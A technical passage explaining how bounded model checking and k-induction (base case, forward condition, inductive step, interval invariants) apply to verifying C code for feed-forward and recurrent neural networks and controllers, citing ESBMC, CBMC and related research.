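ESBMC applies the same bound k to every loop, including nested ones, so k only has to reach the length of the longest loop, not the sum or product of the lengths. Sena and colleagues' digit network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 24 neurons and 10 outputs. Its longest loop adds up the 784 products for one neuron in the first hidden layer, so with an increment of 1 the forward condition first holds in round 784.

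| Network | Rounds at increment 1 | Multiplications in the first layer | Multiplications in all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-24-24-10 | 784 | 784 × 24 = 18,816 | 19,632 |
| 784-50-50-10 | 784 | 784 × 50 = 39,200 | 42,200 |
| 784-512-512-10 | 784 | 784 × 512 = 401,408 | 668,672 |

The number of rounds is therefore a poor predictor of how hard the last one is. This number also depends on how the programmer wrote the code. A single loop over all the weights of the first layer would implement the same network but need 18,816 rounds.

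For the digit network, the 783 rounds without an output to check still take work. If the code computes one neuron at a time, round k stops inside the first neuron's loop, after k products. A tool that starts over in every round would process 1 + 2 + … + 783 = 306,936 products in these rounds, almost 16 times the number in the complete network.

The search can also end too early because of ESBMC's default maximum bound, which its documentation gives as 50 for incremental checking. This is enough for the vowel networks, whose longest loop covers 25 pixels, but a run on the digit network would end without a verdict unless the user raised the maximum with `--max-k-step`. ESBMC can reuse the solver's work from earlier rounds, but Dantas and colleagues warn that memory use can then become prohibitive at depths above 500, especially with large loop bodies and many symbolic variables.

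Even a single complete unrolling may take too long. In *Function Contracts for Bounded Model Checking of C Programs*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested code with 256 loop iterations, the length that the encryption standard ML-KEM prescribes. ESBMC exceeded a 600-second limit, and CBMC took 599.7 seconds. The formula grows with the number of iterations multiplied by the number of calls to the function that contains the loop. They therefore verify the function once against a contract, which states what the function requires and guarantees, and then use the contract in place of each call. With 10 iterations and 10 calls, this cut the time from 42.0 seconds to 1.8.

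A network could use one contract for the function that computes a neuron, but it would be difficult to make that contract precise enough. If it guaranteed only that the sum lies in some range, the solver could assign the sum values that the real weights never produce. Wang and colleagues confirm that a contract weaker than the code can cause false alarms.

### Choosing the increment

ESBMC starts at k = 1, so with `--k-step 100` it would try the bounds 1, 101, 201 and so on up to 801, and finish the digit network in nine rounds instead of 784. Overshooting 784 adds almost no work, because constant folding shows that the surplus copies of the loop body never run. All executions of a feed-forward network have the same number of iterations, so all counterexamples to an assertion about its output are equally long. The usual objection to a larger step, that it may miss the shortest counterexample,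 therefore hardly matters here. It does matter for loops whose length depends on the input, where the surplus copies can run for some inputs and stay in the formula.

A tool can also skip the rounds when it can determine a loop's limit from the code. CBMC does this for many loops, including some that may stop early. The CProver manual's example is a loop with the condition `i < 100` that exits early if a function with an unknown result returns true. CBMC unrolls this loop fully without a limit from the user.

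When this fails, the user can set a separate limit for each loop. For the digit network, the limits could be 784 for the loop over the pixels and 24 for the loop over the neurons. In the experiments in *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024), separate limits were faster than incremental unrolling, which can be slow when a program contains many nested loops. If unwinding assertions are on, a limit that is too low causes an assertion to fail rather than producing a false proof.

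Small bounds are enough for much of the software outside neural networks. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025), a study of memory-safety checks on embedded software, 63% of the loops needed a bound of 3 or less. Most of these loops processed linked lists or variable-length data. Loops with a fixed number of iterations needed complete unrolling, and neural-network code consists almost entirely of such loops.

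Generated code that writes out every multiplication has no loops and therefore no unwinding assertions. The forward condition then holds in the first round, provided that the harness has no loops either. For the digit network, the solver would receive much the same formula as after 784 rounds on the version with loops, so generating the code this way saves the time spent on the earlier rounds but does not make the final check easier.

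### Where the condition never closes

The forward condition can be impractical to prove when the length of a loop depends on the input. Rocha and colleagues' example computes n·a by adding a constant a to a running total n times, where n is an arbitrary 32-bit unsigned integer of at least 1. F(k) stays satisfiable until k covers the largest possible n, which is 4,294,967,295. Reaching that k would take about 50 days even at a thousand rounds per second, which is much faster than any real solver could manage on formulas of that size.

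Network code can have the same problem if someone checks a function without its caller. In Sena and colleagues' 2020 harness, the function that rescales pixels takes the image size as a 16-bit argument. The harness passes the constant 5, so the loop finishes after five iterations. If a harness left the size arbitrary, the loop could run 65,535 times.

The user can restrict such a loop so that the check finishes. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* describes a correct program with an unbounded loop on which incremental bounded model checking does not succeed. When the loop's condition is changed to `x > 0 && x < 3`, the method proves the program safe after two complete unrollings, but the proof applies only to the restricted program. Similarly, if the user limits n with an `assume`, the verdict does not cover values above that limit.

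Control software often contains a loop that is meant to run forever. In each pass, called a scan, an industrial controller reads its sensors, computes a response and sets its outputs. *ESBMC-Arduino* (2026) applies ESBMC to such programs. Another scan always follows, so F(k) is satisfiable for every k. The base case can therefore find errors in the first k scans, but the forward condition can never rule out later ones.

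A neural network inside such a controller still finishes its own loops on every scan. A harness that calls the network once, with an input that can take any value the sensors could deliver, is therefore enough to prove a property that holds for each scan separately. This does not work for a property that depends on values carried over from one scan to the next, such as a running total that must not overflow. Proving such a property for an endless loop requires the inductive condition.

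## The inductive condition: proving safety for loops of any length

The inductive condition ignores where the program starts. It tests whether k safe states in a row, anywhere in an execution, can lead to an unsafe one. In their 2020 paper, Sena and colleagues write it as follows, for some position n of at least 1:

S(k) = φ(sₙ) ∧ T′(sₙ, sₙ₊₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(sₙ₊ₖ₋₁) ∧ T′(sₙ₊ₖ₋₁, sₙ₊ₖ) ∧ ¬φ(sₙ₊ₖ)

T′ is the transition relation after the tool has havocked the loop's variables, meaning it has given them arbitrary values. The formula describes k + 1 states, where the first k must be safe and the last unsafe. The formula omits the initial condition I, so the solver can choose sₙ freely and the value of n doesn't matter.

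If S(k) is unsatisfiable, k safe states in a row always lead to another safe one. If S(k) is satisfiable, the result is inconclusive, because the solver may have chosen states that the program never reaches. The tool therefore does not report an error, and tries a larger k. Raising k cannot make an unsatisfiable condition satisfiable, because any values that satisfy S(k + 1) contain k + 1 states that satisfy S(k).

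### Why the two checks together prove safety

Suppose B(k) and S(k) are both unsatisfiable, but some execution reaches an unsafe state. Let sₘ be its first unsafe state. Since B(k) is unsatisfiable, the first k states are safe, so at least k states come before sₘ. The k states before it, sₘ₋ₖ to sₘ₋₁, are safe because sₘ is the first unsafe one. T′ allows every step the program can take, so these k + 1 states satisfy S(k) with n = m − k. This contradicts the assumption that S(k) is unsatisfiable, so no execution of any length reaches an unsafe state.

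With k = 1, this is ordinary mathematical induction. The base case is still necessary, because S(k) can be unsatisfiable even when the property is false. For example, if x starts at 0 and never changes, the property x ≥ 1 fails immediately, but S(1) is unsatisfiable because x ≥ 1 would remain true if it were ever true.

The two checks start from different states, so a solver cannot simply extend one check's formula into the other's. According to Dantas and colleagues, ESBMC keeps a separate stack of solver assertions for each check.

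### Havocking

Rocha and colleagues describe how a tool builds the inductive condition from C code. Before the loop, the tool assigns an arbitrary value to every variable that appears in the loop condition, counts the iterations, or changes in the loop body. Other variables keep their values, including the weights in network code, which are constants. Rocha and colleagues criticise an earlier method that assigned arbitrary values to every variable in the program, because it left the solver with too little information.

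A single arbitrary starting state covers every iteration, because the havocked variables can take any values that the variables hold at the start of a pass. They can also take combinations of values that never occur. In the running example from the first section, the sum after two passes lies between −6 and 4, but havocking allows i = 2 with a sum of 100.

The tool must havoc the variables only once, before the first copy of the loop body. A reader could take the notation T′(sᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) to mean that this happens at every step, but then successive states would be unrelated, and almost no property would pass.

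A short C function shows how assuming extra safe states helps. In *2LS for Program Analysis*, Kroening, Malík and colleagues (2023) verify a loop that copies part of a web address. The loop runs while the position `cp` differs from `uri_length - 1`. Each pass asserts `cp < uri_length` and then adds 1 to `cp`. Checking a single pass from an arbitrary `cp` is inconclusive, because `cp` may already be past the end. But if the previous pass was safe, `cp` was below `uri_length` and different from `uri_length - 1`, so it is still below `uri_length` after adding 1. The verifier 2LS proves the assertion by k-induction without other facts about the loop.

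The listing that Rocha and colleagues print for their example havocs the wrong variables. It assigns arbitrary values to `cs`, a record of the program's state, but the loop body reads `i` and `sn`, which still hold their initial values of 1 and 0. A check built exactly as printed would therefore start from the same values as the base case, and it could accept a program whose error appears only in a later iteration.

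### A delayed activation

A recurrent network carries some of its values from one step to the next. The following program, about the smallest possible example, clips each input to the range from 0 to 1, stores the result in `b`, and moves it to `a` one step later.

```c
float clip(float x) { return x > 0 ? (x < 1 ? x : 1) : 0; }

int main(void) {
  float a = 0, b = 0;
  while (1) {
    a = b;
    b = clip(nondet_float());
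    assert(a <= 1);
  }
}
```

The property a ≤ 1 is true, but the loop never ends, so the forward condition cannot prove it. The base case finds no violation at any bound.

S(1) is satisfiable. The solver can choose a = 0 and b = 5, which counts as a safe state because the property does not mention b. After one pass, a = 5. The program never reaches this starting state, because b starts at 0 and afterwards holds a clipped value.

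S(2) requires two safe states before the unsafe one.

| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a₁ | b₁ | b₂ |
| b | b₁ | b₂ = clip(input) | b₃ = clip(input) |
| Required | a₁ ≤ 1 | b₁ ≤ 1 | b₂ > 1 |

In the second state, a holds the havocked value b₁. The formula requires a to be safe there, which excludes b₁ = 5. In the third state, a holds b₂, which is at most 1 because the loop produced it, so S(2) is unsatisfiable. B(2) is also unsatisfiable, because a is 0 in the first two states. Together, these two results prove that a ≤ 1 in every reachable state.

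Anyone with a bounded model checker can run this check by hand, by replacing the body of `main` with a program that has no loop:

```c
float a = nondet_float(), b = nondet_float();   /* havoc */
assume(a <= 1);                                 /* first safe state */
a = b;  b = clip(nondet_float());
assume(a <= 1);                                 /* second safe state */
a = b;  b = clip(nondet_float());
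assert(a <= 1);                                 /* third state */
```

A chain of d variables that passes each value along one place per step would need k = d, because a havocked value at the far end takes d − 1 steps to reach the variable a.

Writing `clip` as `x < 0 ? 0 : (x > 1 ? 1 : x)` would give the same function over the real numbers, but it would allow a safety violation in the program. `nondet_float()` can return NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number", and every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so this version would return NaN unchanged. One pass later `a` would be NaN, `a <= 1` would be false, and the base case would report a genuine violation in the third state, which a proof over the real numbers would miss.

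### True properties that induction cannot prove

Increasing k does not always help. Suppose the small network also has an extra input that can freeze a and b for a step. From the unreachable state a = 0, b = 5, the solver can freeze both values for k − 1 steps and then let them update, which gives k safe states followed by a = 5. S(k) is therefore satisfiable for every k, even though a ≤ 1 holds in every reachable state.

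Rocha and colleagues' transformation removes this obstacle by saving the state before each pass and discarding the execution if the pass changes nothing. This hides no reachable error, because the shortest execution that reaches an error never visits a state twice. Without the frozen steps, S(2) is again unsatisfiable.

Their transformation compares each state only with the one before it. Comparing every pair would also exclude longer cycles of unreachable states, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of k. They warn that this can overwhelm the solver. Even a full comparison does not help if the program also counts its steps, because the counter makes every state different.

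The program from the previous section that adds a constant a to a total n times has the same difficulty. Its loop is far too long to unroll, so induction is a natural method to try. The property is that the total `sn` equals n·a when the loop ends. This property is not inductive on its own, although Rocha and colleagues write that the solver can easily conclude that it is. If n = 10 and a = 1, the solver can choose i = 10 and `sn` = 5, and after one more pass the loop ends with a total of 6 instead of 10. For a larger k, it can start with a wrong total at a lower i. The proof also needs the fact that `sn` is (i − 1)·a at the start of every pass. Such facts are called invariants, and supplying them is the usual remedy. A later section covers the kind that ESBMC infers.

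The inductive condition is still valuable for ordinary C programs. On 142 programs with loops from the 2015 software verification competition, ESBMC scored 66 points with plain bounded model checking and 115 with k-induction. All its k-induction proofs came from the inductive condition rather than the forward condition.

### Which networks need it

A single pass through a feed-forward network does not need the inductive condition. In the running example with y ≤ 6, havocking makes the counter i and the sum arbitrary. S(1) is satisfiable with i = 2 and a sum of 100, S(2) from i = 1, and S(3) from i = 0. Satisfying S(4) requires starting at i = −1, where the loop would read outside the array of weights. If the tool is given the constraint i ≥ 0, S(4) is unsatisfiable. But the forward condition also holds at k = 4 without this constraint, so induction proves nothing new.

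Induction matters when the number of steps has no useful limit. A recurrent network that processes speech has to handle recordings of any length. A controller runs until someone switches it off, and each of its decisions affects the next input it receives. To check the controller's code for any number of steps, a harness would combine that code with a C model of the controlled device and call both once per pass of an endless loop. Each call to the network adds a copy of its arithmetic to the formula, so S(k) contains k copies.

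Inner loops cause a further problem. Rocha and colleagues apply their transformation to every loop, including nested ones. The loop that adds up a neuron's products changes `sum`, so `sum` would receive an arbitrary value before the addition begins. The neuron could then produce any output that its activation function allows. A property that depends only on the range of the activation function could still be proved, like a ≤ 1 above, but one that depends on the weights usually could not. Generated code with every multiplication written out avoids the problem, because the endless loop is then the only loop.

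### Inductive tests for neural controllers

Published inductive proofs for neural controllers mostly concern mathematical models. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) study networks made of piecewise-linear parts such as ReLU. The inputs to such a network divide into regions, in each of which the output is a linear function plus a constant. They compute these regions exactly for two-dimensional sets of inputs. With the regions and an equally simple model of the device, they can compute the exact set of states that the system can reach after one step, then use that set to compute the next.

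The inductive test checks whether the set of states after one step lies inside the initial set. If it does, and the initial set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe for all time. This is induction with k = 1, where the preserved property is "the state lies in the initial set".

They mention the test only as an extreme case of an optimisation, and they report only bounded results. The experiments cover three controllers, with a one-hour limit for each, and compare the method with Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks.

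| Controller | Steps checked by Sotoudeh and Thakur | Steps checked with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51, where it found a violation | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The pendulum balances upright on a motor. Its angle and angular velocity both start between −0.35 and 0.35 and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. It first breaks this limit at step 51, so a bounded check of 50 steps would have found no violation. The quadcopter's 25 safe steps are likewise weak evidence about its later behavior. Sotoudeh and Thakur replaced the pendulum controller's smooth tanh activation function with a piecewise-linear one, so the violation occurs with a modified controller.

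Another approach constrains the network's actions instead of proving the network safe. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the source of the three controllers, constructs a simpler control program and uses an inductive invariant to prove that this program keeps the device safe in a mathematical model. The program then runs alongside the neural controller and can block its unsafe decisions.

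*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) replaces the network with a decision tree trained to imitate it. In one example, a simplified version of the video game Pong, a paddle at the bottom of the screen returns a bouncing ball. The invariant is that a ball starting in a certain set of states returns to that set within a fixed number of steps, calculated from the height of the screen and the ball's lowest speed. Once a solver has checked one such round trip, the same argument covers every later one. The states in between may lie outside the set, and k-induction allows a similar freedom. The proof is again about a mathematical model, and it applies to the tree rather than the original network.

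*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) presents a method that automatically infers invariants for recurrent networks. An invariant that limits the values carried from step to step lets a verifier replace a question about a sequence with simpler questions about networks without recurrence. In the delayed-activation example, b ≤ 1 would be such an invariant. The prototype was orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier method. The method analyses the network as a mathematical function and does not cover the code that runs it.

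### Barrier certificates

Control engineers use a form of induction based on a barrier certificate, a function h that assigns a number to every state and separates the safe states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses the one-step version for systems with a neural controller. The function is at most 0 in initial states and above 0 in unsafe ones, and each step from a state that is not unsafe takes h to at most λ times its current value, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Since h starts at or below 0, it stays there, and the system never becomes unsafe.

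This condition can be too strict for a function that rises briefly before it falls. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes it over k steps. A single step may raise h by up to ε, but after k steps h must be no higher than it was before them, and h must be above (k − 1)·ε in every unsafe state. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, h is at most 0 after every second step and at most 0.1 in between, and it is above 0.1 in every unsafe state.

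In the main example, the neural network is the certificate, not the controller. It has four hidden neurons, and the system has two variables whose equations contain exponentials and squared sines and cosines. A solver rejected the first candidate. The team retrained the network with 20 extra points near the counterexample, and the solver accepted the second candidate with k = 2. The second candidate fails the ordinary one-step test because the solver found a counterexample in a tiny region of the initial set.

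Wooding and colleagues conclude that only the k-step conditions could give a valid solution. Their test does not prove this, because another function might pass with k = 1. The relaxed conditions did make a certificate easier to find. Across their simulations, the k-step search generally needed fewer rounds of retraining than the one-step search, and in several cases it succeeded at the first attempt.

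The conditions in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) match B(k) and S(k) closely. One condition requires h to be at most a limit δ in the first K states. Another requires that if h is at most δ in K states in a row, it is also at most δ in the next state. A third requires h to be above δ in every unsafe state. The paper cites the result that a system is safe if and only if it has such a certificate, and this holds for every K, including 1.

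Alavi and colleagues work with monotone systems, in which raising any variable or input never lowers a variable at the next step. They divide the states into boxes. Because both the system and h are monotone, checking the lowest and highest corners of a box is enough to check all the states inside it, so the method needs only simulator outputs at a limited number of points.

One test used a traffic model with 1,000 variables, in which every density starts at 5 or less and must never exceed 40 for any input between 0 and 7.5. With K = 50,000, the method proved this in about nine minutes from 151,001 simulator queries. It also trained a neural controller and a certificate together for a network of 9,000 coupled oscillators, using K = 2 and 9,007 queries. The largest system had 13,659 variables and took about 13 minutes. On all three systems, one rival method did not converge within 12 hours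 and the other ran out of memory.

All these certificates concern mathematical models, and their assumptions can fail in code. Alavi and colleagues assume, without checking, that the system is monotone. The 32-bit SoftSign from the first section is not monotone, so a controller that uses it may not be either. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety* assumes that the controller's output changes only gradually with its input, but a fixed-point controller's output jumps from one representable value to the next. Wooding and colleagues reconstruct the system's equations from a single noise-free run of about seven measurements and a list of terms that must include every term in the true equations.

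### Whether the 2020 experiments used S(k)

Sena and colleagues did check code, and they include S(k) in their definitions and in their rule for reaching a verdict, but their experiments almost certainly did not use it. They write that each step of the algorithm checks two propositions, B(k) and F(k), and they include only these two in their description of incremental bounded model checking. In the paper's outline, they also say they will focus on the base case and the forward condition.

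The command they give for the experiments supports the same conclusion, since it contains `--incremental-bmc`, `--interval-analysis` and an option for fixed-point arithmetic, but no option for k-induction. Dantas and colleagues also treat incremental bounded model checking and k-induction as separate techniques in ESBMC, and describe `--incremental-bmc` only as deeper unrolling and reuse of the solver's earlier work.

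The omission did not affect the experiments, since every network in them was feed-forward. The results are therefore no evidence of how well the inductive condition works on neural-network code.

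## How the three checks combine into one algorithm

Each round of the full algorithm can run all three checks at the same bound k. In their 2020 paper, Sena and colleagues combine them into one formula:

π(k) = B(k) ∨ [F(k) ∧ S(k)]

The program is unsafe if B(k) is satisfiable, and safe if π(k) is unsatisfiable. Otherwise k increases and the next round begins.

Two formulas joined by "or" form an unsatisfiable formula only if each is unsatisfiable. A safe verdict therefore requires that B(k) is unsatisfiable and that at least one of F(k) and S(k) is too. This means the program is safe if the search has found no violation so far and either every loop has finished or the property is inductive.

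The examples in the table are the single neuron from the first section (y ≤ 5 and y ≤ 6) and the delayed activation from the previous section (a ≤ 1).

| B(k) | F(k) | S(k) | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | not needed | not needed | unsafe | y ≤ 5 at k = 4 |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | not needed | safe | y ≤ 6 at k = 4 |
| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | unsatisfiable | safe | a ≤ 1 at k = 2 |
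| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | satisfiable | none yet, raise k | y ≤ 5 at k = 1 |

### Why F(k) and S(k) need separate variables

F(k) describes an execution from the start of the program, while S(k) describes k + 1 states that may lie anywhere. If a tool mixes up the two sets of states, it can declare a faulty program safe. A counter is enough to show this:

```c
unsigned c = 0;
while (1) {
  assert(c != 5);
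  c = c + 1;
}
```

A state here is the value of c at the top of the loop, so the sixth state violates the property. In the first round, B(1) is unsatisfiable because c is 0. F(1) is satisfiable with c = 0 because the loop never finishes. S(1) is satisfiable with c = 4, which is safe but leads to 5. The algorithm should therefore raise k.

Suppose the tool puts F(1) and S(1) into one query and uses the same first state for both. That state would need both c = 0 and c = 4, so the conjunction is unsatisfiable. π(1) is then unsatisfiable too, and the tool reports "safe". With separate variables, F(k) and S(k) are both satisfiable in each of the first five rounds, and the tool then finds the violation with B(6).

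The 2020 definition of S(k) does not fix the position n of its first state. Read literally, it lets the solver choose n = 2 in this example and avoid the clash. But a programmer might well set n to 1. That is harmless when S(k) is checked on its own, but here it would bring back the false proof. B(k) can share variables with the other two formulas because an "or" needs only one side to hold.

Solving the three formulas one at a time removes the danger, and ESBMC's developers described the method this way from early on. In *Handling Unbounded Loops with ESBMC 1.20*, Morse, Cordeiro and colleagues derive a separate formula for each check. A satisfiable base case means the property is violated, and an unsatisfiable forward condition or inductive step means it holds.

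*Counterexample-Guided k-Induction for Fast Bug Detection* (Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, 2017) calls a program correct if F(k) ∨ I(k), where I(k) is the inductive step. Here F(k) and I(k) mean that the checks have passed, so their formulas are unsatisfiable. The "or" is consistent with the "and" in π(k) because at least one check has passed exactly when the two formulas are not both satisfiable. ESBMC's documentation still uses the 2017 notation, in which ¬B(k) means that the program has a bug.

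*ESBMC v6.0* (Gadelha, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) already contains both the decision rule and the 2020 paper's slip about φ(s) ∧ ψ(s), mentioned in the section on the forward condition. There too, φ stands for the states that satisfy the property, and the formulas confirm this. If φ meant error states, B(k) would search for a state without an error and would report every program with a safe initial state as unsafe.

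### The order of the checks

Gadelha, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond k-induction*, give the algorithm as a short loop that starts with k = 1:

1. If k is above the maximum, stop with "unknown".
2. Unwind the program's loops k times.
3. Solve the base case. If it is satisfiable, stop with "unsafe" and print the counterexample.
4. Solve the forward condition. If it is unsatisfiable, stop with "safe".
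5. Solve the inductive condition. If it is unsatisfiable, stop with "safe".
6. Add 1 to k and go back to the first step.

The inductive condition comes last and usually requires the most computation of the three, because arbitrary starting values give the solver a larger space to search. If the checks run strictly in sequence, one slow inductive check can prevent the next base case from ever running.

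In *Handling Loops in Bounded Model Checking of C Programs via k-Induction*, Gadelha, Ismail and Cordeiro therefore also built a parallel version, with one process for each check and a fourth to collect the results. The fourth process may accept an inductive proof at bound k only after the base case has reached the same bound. On 99 competition programs with loops, the sequential version solved 79 and the parallel version 92. One program that only the parallel version solved has an error in its seventh iteration. The parallel base case found the error, while the sequential version ran out of time before reaching that iteration.

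Of the 79 programs the sequential version solved, the base case decided 44, the forward condition 10 and the inductive condition 25.

### When no verdict comes

The search is not guaranteed to terminate. According to *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (2024), ESBMC's procedure stops when it finds an error, finds a proof, or runs out of resources.

*Beyond k-induction* includes a correct program on which the basic algorithm never reaches a verdict. An endless loop reads an input and updates a variable s, which never exceeds 5. An error occurs only if the input is 5 while s is above 5. The base case finds no error because the program is correct, and the forward condition fails because the loop is endless. The inductive condition fails at every k because the solver can start with s = 6, supply k inputs that leave s unchanged, and then supply a 5.

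ESBMC's *Termination and Non-termination* describes all the tool's modes as sound but incomplete, so "unknown" is always a possible answer. A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so an inductive condition that required all its states to differ would eventually become unsatisfiable. This is little help in practice, because two 32-bit variables alone allow 2⁶⁴ states.

*Beyond k-induction* defines "unknown" to mean that the program is safe up to the maximum number of iterations. After a timeout, the program is known to be safe only up to the bound of the last base case that finished. Neither outcome is evidence of an error, but for a feed-forward network they may not be evidence of safety either, because the search may have stopped before any execution reached the assertion about the output.

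Checking a control program often gives different verdicts for different properties. In *ESBMC-Arduino*, properties that do not depend on stored values pass the inductive check at a small k, while those that depend on values carried from one scan to the next may stay unknown.

An early competition version of ESBMC still gave a verdict when k-induction failed or ran out of time. It did so by running a plain search over six iterations without unwinding assertions. Morse and colleagues report that this combination proved 1,670 of 1,805 correct programs, whereas k-induction alone had proved 992 in their training runs. Most of the additional programs are presumably ones in which the search found no error within six iterations, which is not a proof under the rule above. The combination also missed errors in 19 programs.

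### When the first counterexample is the shortest

If k starts at 1 and grows by 1, the first violation that the base case finds needs the fewest loop iterations, because earlier rounds have excluded every violation within a smaller bound. A shorter counterexample is easier to understand. Neither proof check can end the search before the base case finds a violation, since a sound proof is impossible if the program has a reachable error. With a step of 10, the base case would first cover violations at k = 3 and k = 9 in the same round, at k = 11, and the solver could return either.

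"Shortest" refers to the bound k, which ESBMC applies to every loop, not to the length of the execution. Suppose one violation needs two passes through each of four loops, and another three passes through a single loop. ESBMC reports the first violation at k = 2, even though its execution makes eight passes in total and the other makes only three.

### Using failed induction to find errors sooner

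The basic algorithm discards the values that satisfy S(k), because they may start from an unreachable state. In 2017, Gadelha and his co-authors proposed using these values as targets for the base case. If the base case reaches a state from which the previous inductive check found a path to an error, the two paths together form a real counterexample.

On the counter, S(3) yields the path 2, 3, 4, 5. In the fourth round, the base case covers the values 0 to 3, which include 2, so the search ends at k = 4 instead of k = 6. In general, finding an error at depth k takes about k/2 + 1 rounds. Gadelha and colleagues ran preliminary experiments in 2017, adding the targets to the programs by hand. For a program with an error at depth 1,024, the search took 513 rounds, and the time fell from 2,606 to 890 seconds.

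The two searches can meet only if the solver happens to choose a state that the program reaches. This is likely for a counter but much less likely for a neuron's partial sum, which could take billions of values.

### Keeping the solver's work between rounds

The word "incremental" has two meanings in this field. Sena and colleagues use it to mean repeating the check with a growing bound. In incremental solving, the solver also keeps results from earlier rounds.

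When a SAT solver tries a combination of values and runs into a contradiction, it records the cause as a new constraint, called a learned clause, so that it never tries the same combination again. A tool that starts a new solver in every round loses these clauses and has to read the program, unwind the loops and build the formula again.

The solver cannot simply keep every constraint from earlier rounds, because the property part changes. The first round checks whether the first state is unsafe, and the second checks whether either of the first two states is unsafe. If the solver kept the first check as a constraint, it would look only for executions whose first state is unsafe and miss all later errors.

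Schrammel, Kroening and colleagues (2014), in *Incremental Bounded Model Checking for Embedded Software*, avoid this with an extra true-or-false variable αₖ for each round. Instead of the question Ψ(k), "is one of these states unsafe?", the solver receives

Ψ(k) ∨ αₖ

During round k, the algorithm assumes that αₖ is false, so Ψ(k) has to hold. In later rounds αₖ is true, which satisfies the constraint containing Ψ(k), so Ψ(k) no longer has to hold. Any learned clause that depended on Ψ(k) also contains αₖ, so it is satisfied too. All other learned clauses remain in use.

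They built this into CBMC and tested it on 60 industrial programs, mostly from the car industry. Half of the 60 programs contained an error. They limited the search to ten iterations for the correct programs. For the faulty ones, they ran it until it reached the error, which took 22 iterations on average and 106 at most.

The average speed-up over all programs was just above five, though the medium and hard programs with errors showed the order-of-magnitude drop in run time reported in the abstract. Total run time fell from 11,811 to 2,151 seconds. Solving accounted for 3,317 seconds of the first figure and 582 of the second, so more than two thirds of the time saved came from work outside the solver, such as building formulas. Incremental k-induction was about twice as fast as ordinary k-induction on ten programs that needed two to four rounds.

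These programs all had a single endless main loop, and the tool unrolled the inner loops completely in advance. A neural controller that runs forever has the same structure, but the speed-ups may not carry over to a single pass through a feed-forward network, which has no endless main loop.

Incremental solving is now standard for hardware. Yu, Che and Zhang (2025) build on it in *FRAIG-BMC* and save further work by merging parts of the unrolled circuit that compute the same function. For software, the evidence is mixed. Gadelha and colleagues found that the overhead outweighed the savings for k-induction in an older version of ESBMC, but Dantas and colleagues report speed-ups of more than three times for incremental bounded model checking on programs that need deep unrolling.

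The choice of solver also matters. Dantas and colleagues note that the solver Boolector clears its learned clauses whenever ESBMC adds a new layer of constraints. Boolector is the default in a sample log from ESBMC's usage guide. In the same log, the inductive step runs as a separate check, with its own symbolic execution, encoding and solver call.

### How four tools combine the checks

| Tool | Search for errors | Proof for loops of any length | Combination |
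|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC | base case | inductive condition | three separate checks in one run |
| 2LS | after a failed proof attempt | k-induction with inferred invariants | a new invariant in every round |
| CPAchecker | bounded model checking | k-induction with inferred invariants | invariants improve during the run |
| CBMC | bounded model checking | k-induction in separate passes | unwinding assertions in the same query as the program's own |

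2LS reverses ESBMC's order. Kroening and colleagues explain that in each round, 2LS unwinds the program to depth k, infers an invariant and uses it to attempt a proof. It checks the current unwinding for a counterexample only if the proof fails. CPAchecker also uses invariants, and *Boosting k-Induction with Continuously Refined Invariants* (2015) describes how it refines them as verification proceeds.

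According to ESBMC's own comparison with CBMC, k-induction in CBMC has traditionally taken three separate passes, and CBMC has no forward condition. CBMC does lack a separate check for this, but its unwinding assertions also test whether every loop has finished. CBMC's design is therefore no disadvantage in principle for a feed-forward network, where complete unrolling is enough for a proof. It is a disadvantage for endless loops, because the user has to set up the inductive proof as a separate task.

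## Interval invariants and lookup tables

Invariants strengthen the inductive condition by excluding starting values that the program never reaches. They can also speed up the base case by leaving the solver fewer values to check. Before it unwinds any loop, ESBMC computes its invariants as intervals, which give each variable a lowest and a highest value.

### One layer by hand

Interval analysis starts from the input ranges that the harness allows and computes the range of each later value in turn. The calculation is short if the running example's loop is unrolled into three multiplications.

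| Value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| each input | 0 | 2 |
| 2·x₀ | 0 | 4 |
| −3·x₁ | −6 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| sum | −6 | 6 |
| y = ReLU(sum) | 0 | 6 |

The last row proves y ≤ 6 without a solver. It doesn't settle y ≤ 5, because an interval may contain values that no input produces.

Such values usually appear once a network has a second layer. Take the earlier network f(x, y) = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y), with x and y between 0 and 1. The first hidden neuron ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 5, so the interval for f is 0 to 7, but f never exceeds 5. The first neuron reaches 2 only when y is 0, and the second reaches 5 only when y is 1. Separate intervals cannot express that these maximums are incompatible. More elaborate shapes, such as polyhedra, can express relations between variables. In their 2021 paper, Sena and colleagues leave open whether the smaller search space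 would justify the computation these shapes require.

Intervals can also simplify the program. Here they show, without a solver query, that the ReLU around x + 4y is unnecessary. *ESBMC v7.4* (Menezes, Aldughaim and colleagues, 2023) describes this simplification for any condition that is always true or always false. ESBMC also replaces a variable with a constant if its interval contains only one value.

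### Loops and widening

In a loop, the analysis has to repeat the body until the intervals stop changing, which could take as many passes as the loop has iterations. Tools therefore use widening, which sets an end of an interval to infinity if it has moved since the last visit.

On the looped version of the running example, widening goes as follows.

1. On the first visit to the loop condition, i and sum are both 0.
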